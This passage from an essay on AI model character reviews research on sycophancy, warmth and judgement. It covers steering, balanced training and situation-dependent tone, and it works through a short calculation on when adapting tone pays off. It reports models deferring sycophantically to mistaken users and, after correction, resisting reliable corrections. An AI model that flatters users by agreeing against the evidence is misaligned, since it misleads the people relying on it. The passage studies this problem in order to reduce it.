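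Turning a trait down doesn't improve judgement. Dong and colleagues found that steering changed how readily models acted but didn't significantly change how well they recognised when to act. When the researchers trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. Shapira and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to reduce sycophancy by instructing models not to defer to the user and, in two open models, by steering. Both methods reduced sycophancy but also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones). Removing the few weights that most supported sycophancy also weakened useful updating.

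Training opposing traits together is meant to improve judgement itself. The training examples would include users who are right and users who are wrong, with equally warm replies to both, so that warmth no longer predicts agreement. There is some evidence that this kind of balance works. When Dong and colleagues trained on correct answers to cases that called for action and cases that didn't, sensitivity rose, but the bias also moved. In the over-correction test, models trained with SMART, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve how models reason about a challenge, resisted false claims well. They accepted only 64.8% to 79.6% of valid corrections, though this was still much better than fine-tuning on resistance alone. Neither experiment varied warmth, so it is unknown whether the approach works in a very warm model.

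The remaining option is to make the trait depend on the situation, as Aristotle would have recommended. In Shi and colleagues' disinformation test, models with an adapted tone did better than uniformly warm ones. Models also seem able to make some of the necessary distinctions already, since Shapira and colleagues found that they gave more weight to claims from sources with better records.

Adapting a trait to the situation is better than fixing its level only if the model identifies the situation correctly often enough. Suppose that, on the earlier ten-point scale of gentleness, 9 is right for a bereaved friend and 5 for a novelist who wants criticism, and that the two cases are equally common. A fixed level of 7 gives an average squared error of 4. A model that switches between 9 and 5 but misidentifies a share *q* of cases has an average squared error of 16*q*, so switching is better if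 *q* is less than a quarter. A developer could measure *q* before deciding whether the model should adapt.

A system should adjust its tone to the user's mood but base its verdict on the evidence. A user who is both sad and mistaken needs a gentle reply and a correction, and a system that switches between a warm, agreeable mode and a cold, critical one would give him only one of these. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not change the effect of a verdict, which suggests that tone and verdict can vary separately.
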